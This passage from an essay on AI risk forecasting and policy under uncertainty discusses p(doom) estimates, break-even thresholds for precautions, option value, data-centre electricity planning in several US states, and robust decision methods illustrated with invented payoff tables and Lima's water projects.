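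Hickman (2024) defends numerical estimates of the risk in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. Hickman, who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before moving to Metaculus, points out that people who refuse to give probabilities still describe them in words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write of policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and readers interpret words like that very differently.

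Numbers also allow people to find mistakes in one another's reasoning. Hickman imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Hickman seems not to have noticed, but the mistake supports the argument, because no one could have found it if the person had only called extinction "very unlikely" and the attack "unlikely".

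Hickman's example of a successful forecast is the one on Metaculus about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The question opened on 11 December 2021, and the forecasters' combined probability was 34 percent four days later, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Meanwhile, one magazine had said Russia probably wouldn't attack, and a broadcaster had published an article saying it would not. This is good evidence that probabilities can be useful for an event with few precedents. But the forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border and knew the answer within three months, advantages that forecasters of extinction don't have.

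Hickman's case for accountability has a similar weakness. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so Hickman proposes tracking who is repeatedly wrong about AI progress over shorter periods. That would identify people whose views on progress deserve less trust but, on the evidence so far, not whose p(doom) to believe.

The case for comparing risks is stronger. A government has to divide its money among asteroids, climate change, AI and other dangers, and it can do so only by judging some more serious than others. The table compares estimates of the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 with estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. The last two rows are from *The Economics of p(doom)*, which reports Metaculus's March 2026 forecast and the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate.

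| Who made the estimate | All causes | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the tournament | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
| Graduates, asked for a percentage | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| Graduates, asked for "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million | 50% |
| Metaculus | 5% | about 3% | about 60% |
| Ord | 16.7% | about 10% | about 60% |

Estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of up to three million, yet AI's share of the total risk is always between 38 and 60 percent. These shares are rough, because medians for separate questions need not add up. People who disagree widely about the size of the danger may therefore still agree about where to spend the next dollar. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Their agreement does not prove that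 they are right, since many of them have read the same books, and it does not show how much to spend in total.

Hickman and the critics disagree less than they appear to. Hickman says the exact spread of p(doom) forecasts matters less than identifying what might lead to a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's economic effects and its progress on clearly defined tasks.

### Doubt in both directions

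A reader who commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restricting AI would increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor say it probably would.

Their essay anticipates part of this objection. They acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them aside because the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible rule for deciding who has to produce evidence, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. An official who reads their essay and concludes that extinction is too unlikely to plan for is making a forecast no better founded than Hubinger's.

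Ignorance does not justify a moderate probability either. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption in the next fifty years, because he thinks a lower figure would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his figure is about 700 times too high.

Another reader pointed out that it is unclear how p(doom) accounts for the effects of policy, which is a problem for both sides. The number usually includes whatever the forecaster expects governments to do. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1 percent chance because strict laws seem likely. If the government then dropped those laws because the risk looked low, the forecast would lose its basis. With asteroids, forecasters can first estimate the risk if nobody does anything. For AI, it is hard to say what "doing nothing"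 would mean, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend would avoid this problem, but they would be just as hard to justify.

### The number implied by a choice

Another reply is that a government can't avoid having a probability, because its decisions imply one. Suppose a government normally spends up to $10 million to save a life, and officials propose a $10 billion programme of AI safety research. The programme must save 1,000 lives on average to be worth the money. With about eight billion lives at stake, lowering the probability of extinction by one in eight million would achieve that. If the programme would remove 1 percent of the risk, it is worth the money as long as the risk is above 1 in 80,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk were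 lower than that.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number when they say that Khan's 15 percent is about a thousand times higher than anything they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. That puts their limit for using the word at about 0.015 percent, which is not their estimate of the risk. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues published four theses in which they favour a broad set of defences against AI risks but give no probability of catastrophe.

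But a decision implies less than this reply suggests, because the government that turned down the programme might think extinction quite likely and still believe that the research would achieve nothing. On the figures above, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 300 times the level at which the programme pays for itself, and the experts' 3 percent is about 2,400 times, so their disagreement does not affect the decision. The assumption that the programme would remove 1 percent of the risk matters much more. It is also a guess, but officials can learn something about it by funding a few projects and seeing whether the methods work on existing AI systems.

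## When is it worse to act too late than too early?

The break-even calculation for the research programme works for any precaution. Suppose a danger has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs C would prevent a share e of that loss. On average the precaution saves p × e × L, so it is worth paying for when

p > C / (eL)

If a law would cost $2 billion and prevent 30 percent of a $50 billion loss, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of the loss is above 2 / (0.3 × 50), or about 13 percent.

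The threshold depends on the relative costs of the two errors. If the government passes the law and the danger does not come, it wastes $2 billion. If it doesn't pass the law and the danger comes, it keeps the $2 billion but loses the $15 billion the law would have saved, for a net loss of $13 billion. A missed warning therefore costs 6.5 times as much as a false alarm, and the law is worth passing even if six in seven such warnings are false.

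Suppose forecasters agree only that the probability is between 6 and 30 percent. The table applies the rule to three invented policies against the same $50 billion loss.

| Policy | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worth its cost above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A testing laboratory | $0.1 billion | 4% | 5% |
| Licences for the largest AI models | $2 billion | 30% | 13% |
| Licences for every AI model | $12 billion | 60% | 40% |

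The laboratory is worth its cost across the forecasters' whole range, while requiring licences for every model is never worth it within that range. A doubtful forecast can therefore justify a cheap step without justifying a costly one. A better forecast would help only in deciding whether to require licences for the largest models.

As with the research programme, the result depends on e, which is a guess. If licences for the largest models prevented only 10 percent of the loss, the threshold would rise from 13 percent to 40 percent. The rule also treats a $50 billion loss as 50 times as bad as a $1 billion loss. People who buy fire insurance don't think that way, because losing a house would hurt them far more than paying the premiums does. If a loss is large enough to ruin a country, it makes sense to act at a somewhat lower probability than the formula gives.

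### What waiting is worth

The rule assumes that the government must decide now or never. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why being able to decide later matters when one of the choices is irreversible. A government that leaves a valley alone can still dam it next year, but it can't get the valley back after damming it. Waiting may therefore be better even if the dam looks worthwhile on average. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They count losing the chance to see how things turn out first as part of the cost of investing.

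Suppose a power plant costs 100 and returns 180 if there is demand for its electricity, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of demand is 0.6, building now is worth 0.6 × 180 − 100 = 8 on average, so under the simple rule the company should build.

But suppose the company can wait a year to find out whether demand is coming, and build only if it is. The delay cuts the return to 160, so waiting is worth 0.6 × (160 − 100) = 36. Compared with building now, waiting saves 40 on average, because four times in ten the company avoids spending 100 on a useless plant. It also costs 12 on average, because six times in ten the company earns 20 less. The difference, 28, is the option value, the benefit of keeping the choice open until the company knows more.

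Waiting is worse than building now if the delay reduces the return enough. If the return falls to 110, perhaps because a rival has signed up most of the customers, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the company should build now. The two choices are equally good when the delayed return is about 113.

Waiting also helps only if the company learns something during the year. If it learns nothing, building is then worth 0.6 × 160 − 100 = −4, and the company has given up the original 8. An official who proposes waiting two years for better evidence should therefore be able to say what evidence is likely to arrive.

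Sometimes the company can pay to reduce what it would lose by waiting. If spending 5 now on land and permits would keep the delayed return at 160 instead of 110, then spending the 5 and waiting is worth 36 − 5 = 31, far more than building now or simply waiting.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to act early. If a developer publishes a dangerous AI model for anyone to download, no government can recall the copies, so a government that waits in order to keep its options open may lose the chance to prevent the release.

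### Electricity for data centres

American electricity companies now face this decision because of AI. A large power plant takes years to build and lasts for decades, so they must decide whether to build one before they know how many data centres will need power.

The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. It forecasts 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent. The largest single adjustment, which raised the forecast by 20 percent, was to assume that the servers answering users' requests work harder and draw more power when idle.

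EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, instead varies how many of the planned data centres it assumes companies will finish. In EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low forecast includes most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, and data centres use 9 percent of the country's electricity in 2030. In the high forecast, they use 17 percent. The table also includes an older International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast that Smith and colleagues use for comparison.

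| Forecaster | Published | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Multiple of use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Early 2025 | About 430 | 2.2 |
| EPRI | Early 2026 | About 390 to 800 | 2.0 to 4.2 |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | 649 (range 521 to 843) | 3.4 (2.7 to 4.4) |

Forecasters have also revised their figures quickly. Utility Dive reports that in 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF raised its main forecast for 2030 to 118 gigawatts (GW), 52 percent above the outlook it had published the previous December. A second forecast, based on expected deliveries of AI chips, differed from the main one by 42 GW, more than four times New York City's peak demand. Installed capacity in 2025 was 16 percent above BloombergNEF's forecast. By contrast, Smith and colleagues' new estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the range their laboratory had published earlier.

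Even the lowest forecast in the table has data centres doubling their electricity use between 2024 and 2030. The first few new power plants are therefore a fairly safe investment for the country as a whole, and only the last few depend on the high forecasts. But each electricity company serves one region, and a national forecast doesn't show whether developers will build in that region or elsewhere.

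### Requests that may come to nothing

When forecasting local demand, electricity companies rely heavily on developers' requests to connect to the grid. In April 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, published a legally required forecast that demand would reach about 368 GW by 2032, compared with its record of 85.5 GW (ERCOT, 2026). Its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said in the same announcement that ERCOT believed the forecast was too high.

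By then developers had asked to connect 446 GW of large projects by 2033. They had submitted no studies for 321 GW, according to ERCOT, and only 5.9 GW was already drawing power. Data centres made up almost 90 percent of the queue (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). Matthew Boms, who runs a Texas energy trade group, says in ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* that speculators could join the queue just by filling in an information form. A developer choosing between three sites also has a reason to apply at all three, so three electricity companies may count the same data centre.

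Texas is now sorting the requests by how far each project has advanced. In June ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify for its first joint study, and the state's regulator told ERCOT to base its long-term forecast only on the most mature projects.

### Who pays if the data centres don't come?

In December 2025 regulators in Georgia let the state's main electricity company, Georgia Power, add about 10,000 megawatts of capacity. Fortune (2025) reports that 80 percent of it would go to data centres. Construction will cost $16.3 billion, but the regulators' staff expected customers to pay $50 billion to $60 billion over several decades, including interest and the company's guaranteed profit, according to Newsday. If the data centres paid none of this, Georgia Power's 2.7 million existing home and business customers would pay about $20,000 each on average.

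The staff had earlier called much of the expansion speculative and warned that household bills could rise by $20 a month or more, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. They proposed building in stages, a plan described in Habersham's *Georgia Power’s data center-driven energy expansion plan faces final hearings*. Regulators would have approved just over 3,000 megawatts immediately, enough for existing contracts and a small margin, and another 4,298 megawatts only after Georgia Power had signed contracts with new data centres. The company would have built at once for the demand it was sure of and waited to commit to much of the rest.

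Ten days before the vote, the staff agreed to the full expansion in return for Georgia Power's promise to use revenue from new customers to put "downward pressure" on rates through 2031, worth at least $8.50 a month to a typical household. The Cobb County Courier's *Georgia Power's plan for powering data centers* reports that the staff testified the promise would apply even if the expected demand never came. Jason Shaw, who chaired the Georgia Public Service Commission, said that data centres, or Georgia Power itself if necessary, would pay for the new plants, not existing customers.

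But the promise ends in 2031, while the payments continue for decades. The promise protects households fairly well if the forecast proves wrong soon, but much less if data centres arrive and then close or move away in the mid-2030s. The staged plan would have reduced that risk, but it could have caused a delay if the demand turned out to be real.

### The cost of too little power

Acting too late could be expensive too. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports on a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. It covers PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. In the study's worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, compared with its planning standard of one day in ten years. On those days operators would have to cut off some customers, but not the whole region, and possibly only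 for a short time.

In a power shortage, large users could cut their consumption so that households keep their supply. ERCOT has been building a control-room system for ordering large users to do so, starting with those that share a site with a power plant. Some electricity companies also offer faster connections to data centres that agree to use less when the grid is under strain. If data centres can reduce their demand in an emergency, a shortage does less harm to everyone else, which weakens the case for building plants early.

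Delay also costs developers money. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a pause in all new data-centre connections to ERCOT's grid during an audit. Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that BloombergNEF warned the pause could cost the affected projects up to $15 billion. That is almost as much as the construction cost of Georgia's expansion, but it is spread over about five times as many gigawatts and falls first on developers, who chose to take the risk.

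### Contracts that shift the risk

Ohio found a way to learn more about demand without simply waiting. In July 2025 the state's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered the electricity company AEP Ohio to adopt special terms for data centres, partly to protect other customers from the cost of underused equipment. According to the law firm Vorys, a large data centre must now pay for up to 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less, compared with 65 percent before. The contract lasts at least eight years after a build-up period of up to four years. A customer that leaves early must pay all the remaining minimum charges or, where the terms allow it, an exit fee of three years' charges. AEP, the parent company, adds that developers must prove they can afford these commitments.

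After the regulator approved the terms, AEP Ohio cut its forecast of new demand from large customers from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to Utility Dive. The terms gave developers who were only holding a place in the queue a reason to leave, but some of the 17 GW removed from the forecast may have been real projects that went to states with easier terms. Ohio manufacturers think even the lower forecast is inflated.

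Other states are doing the same. The NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026) counts 51 approved sets of terms for large customers and 26 proposed ones. EPRI reports that Dominion proposed a minimum contract of 14 years in Virginia. Even 14 years is much shorter than the life of most power plants, so other customers still bear some of the risk. Those customers could also pay more if regulators divide the cost of new equipment badly. Experts told Utility Dive that it is too soon to know how well the terms work.

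### Preparing for AI in general

Many people argue that governments should plan for AGI to arrive soon, even with no guarantee that it will, because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues set out the arguments for and against this view.

If very powerful AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments were not ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulation could be chaotic. If governments prepared for that date and it arrived only in 2050, they would have hired experts and built testing and monitoring systems earlier than necessary, but could have used them in the meantime.

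But acting early on speculative dangers leaves governments less money for present ones. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and restrictions on open models could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Badly designed rules might also hinder people who use AI to defend against attacks.

Both arguments can be right, because they are mostly about different policies. The case for preparing early is about laboratories and expert staff, which are cheap and useful in any case, while the case against it is about restrictive rules, which may be neither. Sarma and colleagues themselves say that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would do far more harm than building testing systems too early. That is a good reason to build testing systems, but it doesn't show that a restrictive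 law would be justified.

titotal, the physicist who criticised the AI 2027 model, was worried about people who made major life decisions because of it. The critique ended by advising readers to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and to avoid actions that would backfire if they were badly wrong about AI. One reader was more worried about governments. If forecasts like AI 2027 helped to justify a more hostile policy towards China, they might make a war between great powers more likely, and nobody could undo that if AGI then failed to arrive.

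A writer who works on AI governance replied that doing nothing is also a bet, usually on a future in which it makes sense to stay in one's current job. The writer thought that most people were reacting too little to AI, so it was odd to aim the warning at the few who were reacting strongly. Those few were doing things like saving less, having children later or leaving a computer science degree to work on AI safety. To the writer, these looked like reasonable hedges that people could recover from. (The writer also doubted that any plan would work well whether AGI was near or far.)

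Not acting on an AI forecast is a bet, but some ways of hedging against the forecast are worse than they look. Someone who puts off having children for several years may be unable to have them later. Saving less is hardly a hedge, since it leaves people worse off if AI takes their jobs without making everyone rich.

People who do little are not necessarily underreacting, either. A nurse who thinks AI is very dangerous may have no way to reduce the danger. In the formula, e is then close to zero, so even an easy action has a very high threshold. A minister who can pass laws and fund laboratories has a larger e, and so has much less excuse for doing nothing.

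### How far the asymmetry goes

Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the asymmetry between the two errors to justify almost any amount of precaution. The threshold probability, C / (eL), shrinks as the loss L grows. With a loss of $50 billion, the threshold for the $2 billion law is 13 percent. If the law's supporters put the loss at $50 trillion instead, the threshold falls to about 1 in 7,500. As with Pascal's wager, anyone who can set L as high as they like can justify any precaution that has some chance of helping.

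A broad policy is harder to justify when officials judge each extra step separately. In the earlier table, licences for the largest models cost $2 billion and prevent 30 percent of the loss, while licences for every model cost $12 billion and prevent 60 percent. A government that already licenses the largest models would spend another $10 billion to prevent another $15 billion of loss if the danger is real. The extension is therefore worth its cost only if the danger is more than 67 percent likely, whereas the threshold is 40 percent when the whole policy is compared with doing nothing.

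A large enough L would still justify the extension, unless the precaution could itself cause a disaster. Suppose it has a probability q of causing a loss as large as the one the government fears, as a hostile policy towards a rival might do by starting a war. The precaution is then worth

(p × e − q) × L − C

If the precaution creates more risk than it prevents (q > p × e), increasing L makes it look worse. For very large losses, the decision depends almost entirely on whether the precaution prevents more risk than it creates, which can't be determined from the size of the loss.

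Electricity planners face a milder version of this problem, since they could always justify one more power plant by citing the harm a blackout would do. PJM's standard of one day of shortage in ten years sets how much capacity is enough. Governments have no such agreed standard for AI, and one would be harder to apply because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the record of past blackouts.

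## How can policy be chosen without trusted probabilities?

An action threshold helps officials only if they can tell whether the probability of the danger is above or below it. Suppose one respected adviser puts the probability of fast AI progress at 5 percent and another puts it at 50. If the threshold for a licensing law is 13 percent, the first will oppose the law and the second will support it, and averaging their numbers gives a figure that neither believes. Decision theorists have devised several rules for this situation that compare how each policy would turn out in each possible future, without using probabilities.

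In this example, a ministry can impose an emergency restriction on training large AI models, wait, or build up the state's capacity by hiring experts, opening a testing laboratory and reviewing its policy regularly. AI may then progress fast, progress gradually or stall. The payoffs in the table are invented, and zero means the country ends up as well off as it is today.

| Policy | Fast progress | Gradual progress | Stall | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
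|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency restriction | 60 | −20 | −50 | −50 | 90 |
| Waiting | −100 | 10 | 40 | −100 | 160 |
| State capacity with regular reviews | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The maximin rule picks the policy with the best worst payoff. That is capacity, which never pays less than 10.

A policy's regret is the difference between its result and that of the best policy for the same future. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Under fast progress, restriction is best and yields 60, while capacity yields 10, so capacity's regret is 50. Under gradual progress, capacity is the best policy, so its regret is zero. In a stall, waiting is best and yields 40, while capacity yields 10, so capacity's regret is 30. Capacity is again selected because its largest regret is 50, compared with 90 for restriction and 160 for waiting.

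The two rules can disagree. If one future is terrible whatever the government does, maximin bases the choice on that future, while it has little effect under the regret rule because no policy would have done much better. Maximin can also mean giving up a lot for very little. It would rank a policy that yielded 11 in every future above the capacity policy, even though switching would gain 1 in two of the futures and lose 19 in the other.

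In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing. This means asking what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. If an outcome of zero is good enough, capacity succeeds in all three futures, waiting in two and restriction in one.

Probabilities can now be used as a check. Call the probability of fast progress p, and split the rest equally between gradual progress and a stall. The average payoffs are

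restriction: 95p − 35

waiting: 25 − 125p

capacity: 20 − 10p

Capacity has the highest average whenever p is between about 4 and 52 percent, so the advisers who said 5 and 50 percent can both recommend it without agreeing on p.

### Policies worth having on any timeline

Sarma and colleagues make a similar case for real policies. They divide AI policies into those worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology, and those that make sense only on a particular timeline. For governments, the first group includes technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track what they can do, and forums for international coordination. For AI companies, it includes safety research.

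Sarma and colleagues think these investments last because they do not depend on one technical design. Someone who has learned to test language models can probably learn to test whatever replaces them. A rule that applies only to models trained with a certain amount of computing power may become outdated sooner. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that developers have recently made large gains by improving models after the main training and by letting them compute for longer when they answer.

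The policies that depend on a timeline include the strict near-term safety requirements and the wait-and-see approach to jobs discussed earlier. Some policies need to be split into two parts that start at different times. A government can hold back extra unemployment benefits until people start losing jobs, but setting up the benefit system and the retraining programmes takes years of legislation and administration, so that work is worth doing early on almost any timeline.

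Sarma and colleagues also want support for AI research, computing infrastructure and training to continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. This is harder to accept as a policy for every future, because such support could make fast progress more likely. An official who thinks fast progress is the most dangerous future would not call that robust. The recommendation also rests on the assumption that American leadership in AI is worth having, which people dispute.

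In another RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the same idea to national strategy. They advise the United States to prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and keeping as many options open as possible, rather than focusing on winning the race to AGI or trying to slow it.

### When the preparation comes too late

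Capacity did well in the table because its payoff under fast progress was 10. That payoff depends on the laboratory being open and staffed when the ministry needs it. If the laboratory takes four years to set up and dangerous systems arrive in two, the country has spent its time and money on an unfinished laboratory, and capacity's payoff under fast progress falls from 10 to −60.

Restriction is now the best option under both of the first two rules. Its worst payoff is −50, compared with −60 for capacity, and its largest regret is 90, compared with 120. Changing one number has changed the recommendation from hiring experts to passing an emergency law.

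Restriction still does harm in two futures out of three, though. If the ministry needs an outcome of at least zero, restriction succeeds in one future while capacity and waiting each succeed in two, so robust satisficing rules it out. If the ministry could accept −50, restriction would be the only policy that is good enough in every future. The choice therefore depends on how large a loss the country could survive, which the ministry can't learn from a decision rule.

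Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, it may arrive before much of the preparation that the RAND review recommends is finished. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it an argument for urgency. That is fair where hurrying helps, but a ministry can't always fit four years of recruitment and construction into one.

The AI governance writer who answered titotal took the objection further, arguing that plans robust to extreme uncertainty may not exist in that field, or may not be very good in any future. The political options over the next two to five years differ greatly from those over several decades. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might join a state government or work with the current administration as soon as possible, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend the first ten becoming an expert. A person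 who tried to follow both plans might do neither well.

A plan can be robust and still poor. The table shows this if we add a compromise, perhaps a weak licensing law with a small testing office, that has a payoff of −10 in every future. With capacity arriving late, the compromise has the highest worst-case payoff (−10) and the smallest maximum regret (70), so it wins on both rules. But if gradual progress and a stall remain equally likely, at least one of restriction and late capacity does better on average, whatever the probability of fast progress.

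Forecasts matter more when no policy does well in every future. With late capacity, waiting has the highest average payoff when the probability of fast progress is below about 11 percent, capacity when it is between 11 and 31 percent, and restriction when it is higher. The adviser who puts the probability at 5 percent now recommends waiting, the one who puts it at 50 percent recommends restriction, and the ministry has to decide which of them to believe. The writer reached much the same conclusion, that even rough evidence about the odds and payoffs becomes valuable when the best plans for different futures are very different.

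The objection is strongest for an individual, who has only one career, and weaker for a government, which can hire experts and draft an emergency law in the same year.

### How Robust Decision Making works

The rules can only choose among the three policies in the table, so a ministry that dislikes all of them needs a way to find another. Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making around 2000, partly to help find new policies. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water, energy and coastal planning among the method's uses. Analysts usually work through five steps, often more than once.

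1. Officials and analysts agree on what they want to achieve, build a model of how policies affect it, and propose a policy to test.
2. A computer runs the policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. The analysts look for what the failures have in common. A testing laboratory might fail mainly in futures where AI advances quickly and recruitment is slow.
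4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run it again.
5. They compare what each of the surviving policies costs and gives up, and the officials choose.

The third step changes what the ministry needs from forecasters. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The study started with the existing reservoirs and a target of a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any year. It then worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature that would make the reservoirs miss the target. Planners normally forecast the climate first and then design a water system for it.

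The result was a line on a graph separating "too dry" from "wet enough". Climate scientists then needed to judge only how likely the region was to end up on the dry side, which is easier than predicting the climate in detail. However, this simple division does not distinguish a slight shortage from a disastrous one.

In the fourth step, the ministry with the late laboratory might draft narrow emergency powers now, so that it could use them quickly if AI advanced before the laboratory was ready. Suppose this revised policy has payoffs of 15, 25 and 5. Its worst payoff is 5 and its largest regret is 45, so with late capacity it does better than every other policy in the table under both rules. These numbers are invented, and a real ministry might not find such a policy, but comparing the original three more carefully would not produce one.

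Robust Decision Making can still use probabilities, usually at the end. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study of climate policy in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 futures. They then worked out how the best choice varied with the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that standard assumptions about how technologies spread and become cheaper would not hold. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. Officials could use that result without agreeing on an exact probability for either.

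### Fourteen water projects in Lima

Lima, the capital of Peru, has almost ten million people and about 6 millimetres of rain a year. Its water company, SEDAPAL, was considering 14 projects costing $2.7 billion in total, including reservoirs, desalination plants and tunnels through the mountains. It had planned for 2040 by projecting recent growth in demand and assuming the rivers would flow much as they had in the past.

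*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) tested the plan in 300 combinations of future demand and river flow. Climate models projected both increases and decreases in rainfall, so the combinations included monthly changes from a 60 percent fall to a 90 percent rise. The plan counted as successful in a given future if the system could meet at least 90 percent of demand 90 percent of the time. Kalra and colleagues repeated the tests without three projects that SEDAPAL thought it might be unable to build.

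The existing system would fail if demand rose from 855 million cubic metres a year to more than about 920 million, whatever happened to the rivers. SEDAPAL expected demand to reach 1,125 million by 2040, so it needed to act. But in many futures with high demand or dry rivers, no combination of the projects, even all of them together, would supply enough water.

Ten of the projects were enough to succeed in every future where the full plan did. Leaving out the others would save 25 percent of the investment, or more than $600 million. One of the omitted projects, a reservoir with a treatment plant, could even reduce the city's supply in dry years because it drew on the same river as a more effective plant.

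Three projects, costing $794 million, belonged in the best plan regardless of demand, river flow, or whether SEDAPAL could build the difficult projects. Kalra and colleagues recommended starting those three at once and leaving later projects until SEDAPAL knew more. Two of the difficult projects were critical. Without them, the city would have enough water only if demand stayed below SEDAPAL's projection or the future was very wet, and SEDAPAL would do better to spend money on reducing demand than on building the rest of the list.

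According to Kalra and colleagues, the analysis helped SEDAPAL win support from regulators and turned its attention towards pricing and reducing demand. They had worked on the project and were writing in the year that regulators approved the plan, so their study is evidence that the plan was better argued, but it can't show whether the water supply will be better in 2040. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this as a general difficulty, since the methods are fairly new and the policies take decades to play out. Nobody has yet been able to check whether officials who use the methods get better long-run results.

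### What has been tried for AI

*Rebooting AI Governance* (2023) argues for applying these methods to AI policy, and a forum post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, suggests that think tanks share a software model and test their policies in thousands of scenarios. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making for the safety policies of AI companies. It argues that these policies are good at controlling what one company releases but adapt poorly when conditions change elsewhere.

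Other researchers have borrowed parts of the method. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) examines universities' published rules to find where the rules break down as AI takes over more of a familiar activity. The AI first assists a person, then does work the person has delegated, and finally replaces the person. This test is close to the third step of Robust Decision Making, and it needs no forecast of when AI will reach each stage. But it covers only the published rules, which a university may not follow.

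RAND has also run crisis exercises with human participants. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. The scenario involved the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, a global pandemic, and a race by several countries and other groups to obtain similar weapons. Exercises like this can expose gaps that no computer model would include, such as two agencies each expecting the other to act. However, they explore one future in depth, whereas the Lima study tested each plan in 300 futures.

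Xavier's framework for public institutions is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates. Xavier says nobody has tested it empirically yet.

A study like Lima's would be much harder to do for AI. SEDAPAL's analysts could model rivers, reservoirs and pipes and check the model against the existing system. Analysts modeling AI policy would have to estimate how much a licensing law reduces the chance of serious harm, which is one of the main things people disagree about. They could run several rival models instead of choosing one, but however many simulations they ran, they would still miss any danger that all the models leave out.

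### Do the futures contain hidden probabilities?

Robust satisficing can reintroduce probabilities if it ranks policies by counting the futures in which each is good enough. In the original table, with capacity ready in time, waiting is good enough in two futures out of three and restriction in one. An analyst could split fast progress into three futures with the same payoffs, according to whether a company, a government or an open project gets there first. Restriction would then be good enough in three futures out of five and waiting in two, so the ranking would reverse without any new information about AI.

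Counting each future once is much like treating them all as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues, who were among the earliest researchers to use robustness for planning, recognized this in 1972. The group noted that its measure was equivalent to giving every outcome the same probability and scoring it 1 if it was acceptable and 0 if it wasn't.

Maximin and minimax regret depend on which futures are listed but not on how many, so splitting one future into three makes no difference. If the ministry removes the fast-progress column as implausible, waiting has the smallest maximum regret, at 20 compared with 30 for capacity. Removing a future has the same effect on the choice as giving it a probability of zero. Somebody therefore has to judge which futures are plausible, and how that person describes them can affect the choice as much as a forecast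 would.

One response is to test policies against a range of probabilities instead of a list of futures. An official might treat any probability of fast progress between 5 and 50 percent as plausible and look for a policy that does acceptably well across most of that range. However, deciding what counts as "most of the range" seems to require assigning probabilities to the probabilities themselves. Averaging over them then gives a single probability, as it did for the forecaster torn between 10 percent and one in a million.

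Mogensen and Thorstad suggest one could reply that no number in the range has to be correct. If the evidence is vague, the most reasonable opinion may be equally vague, and the whole range may describe it better than any number inside it. Measuring how much of the range favours a policy would then not measure how likely the policy is to be right. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. Researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists but they don't know it. The reply also fails for lists of futures, because exactly one future will happen.

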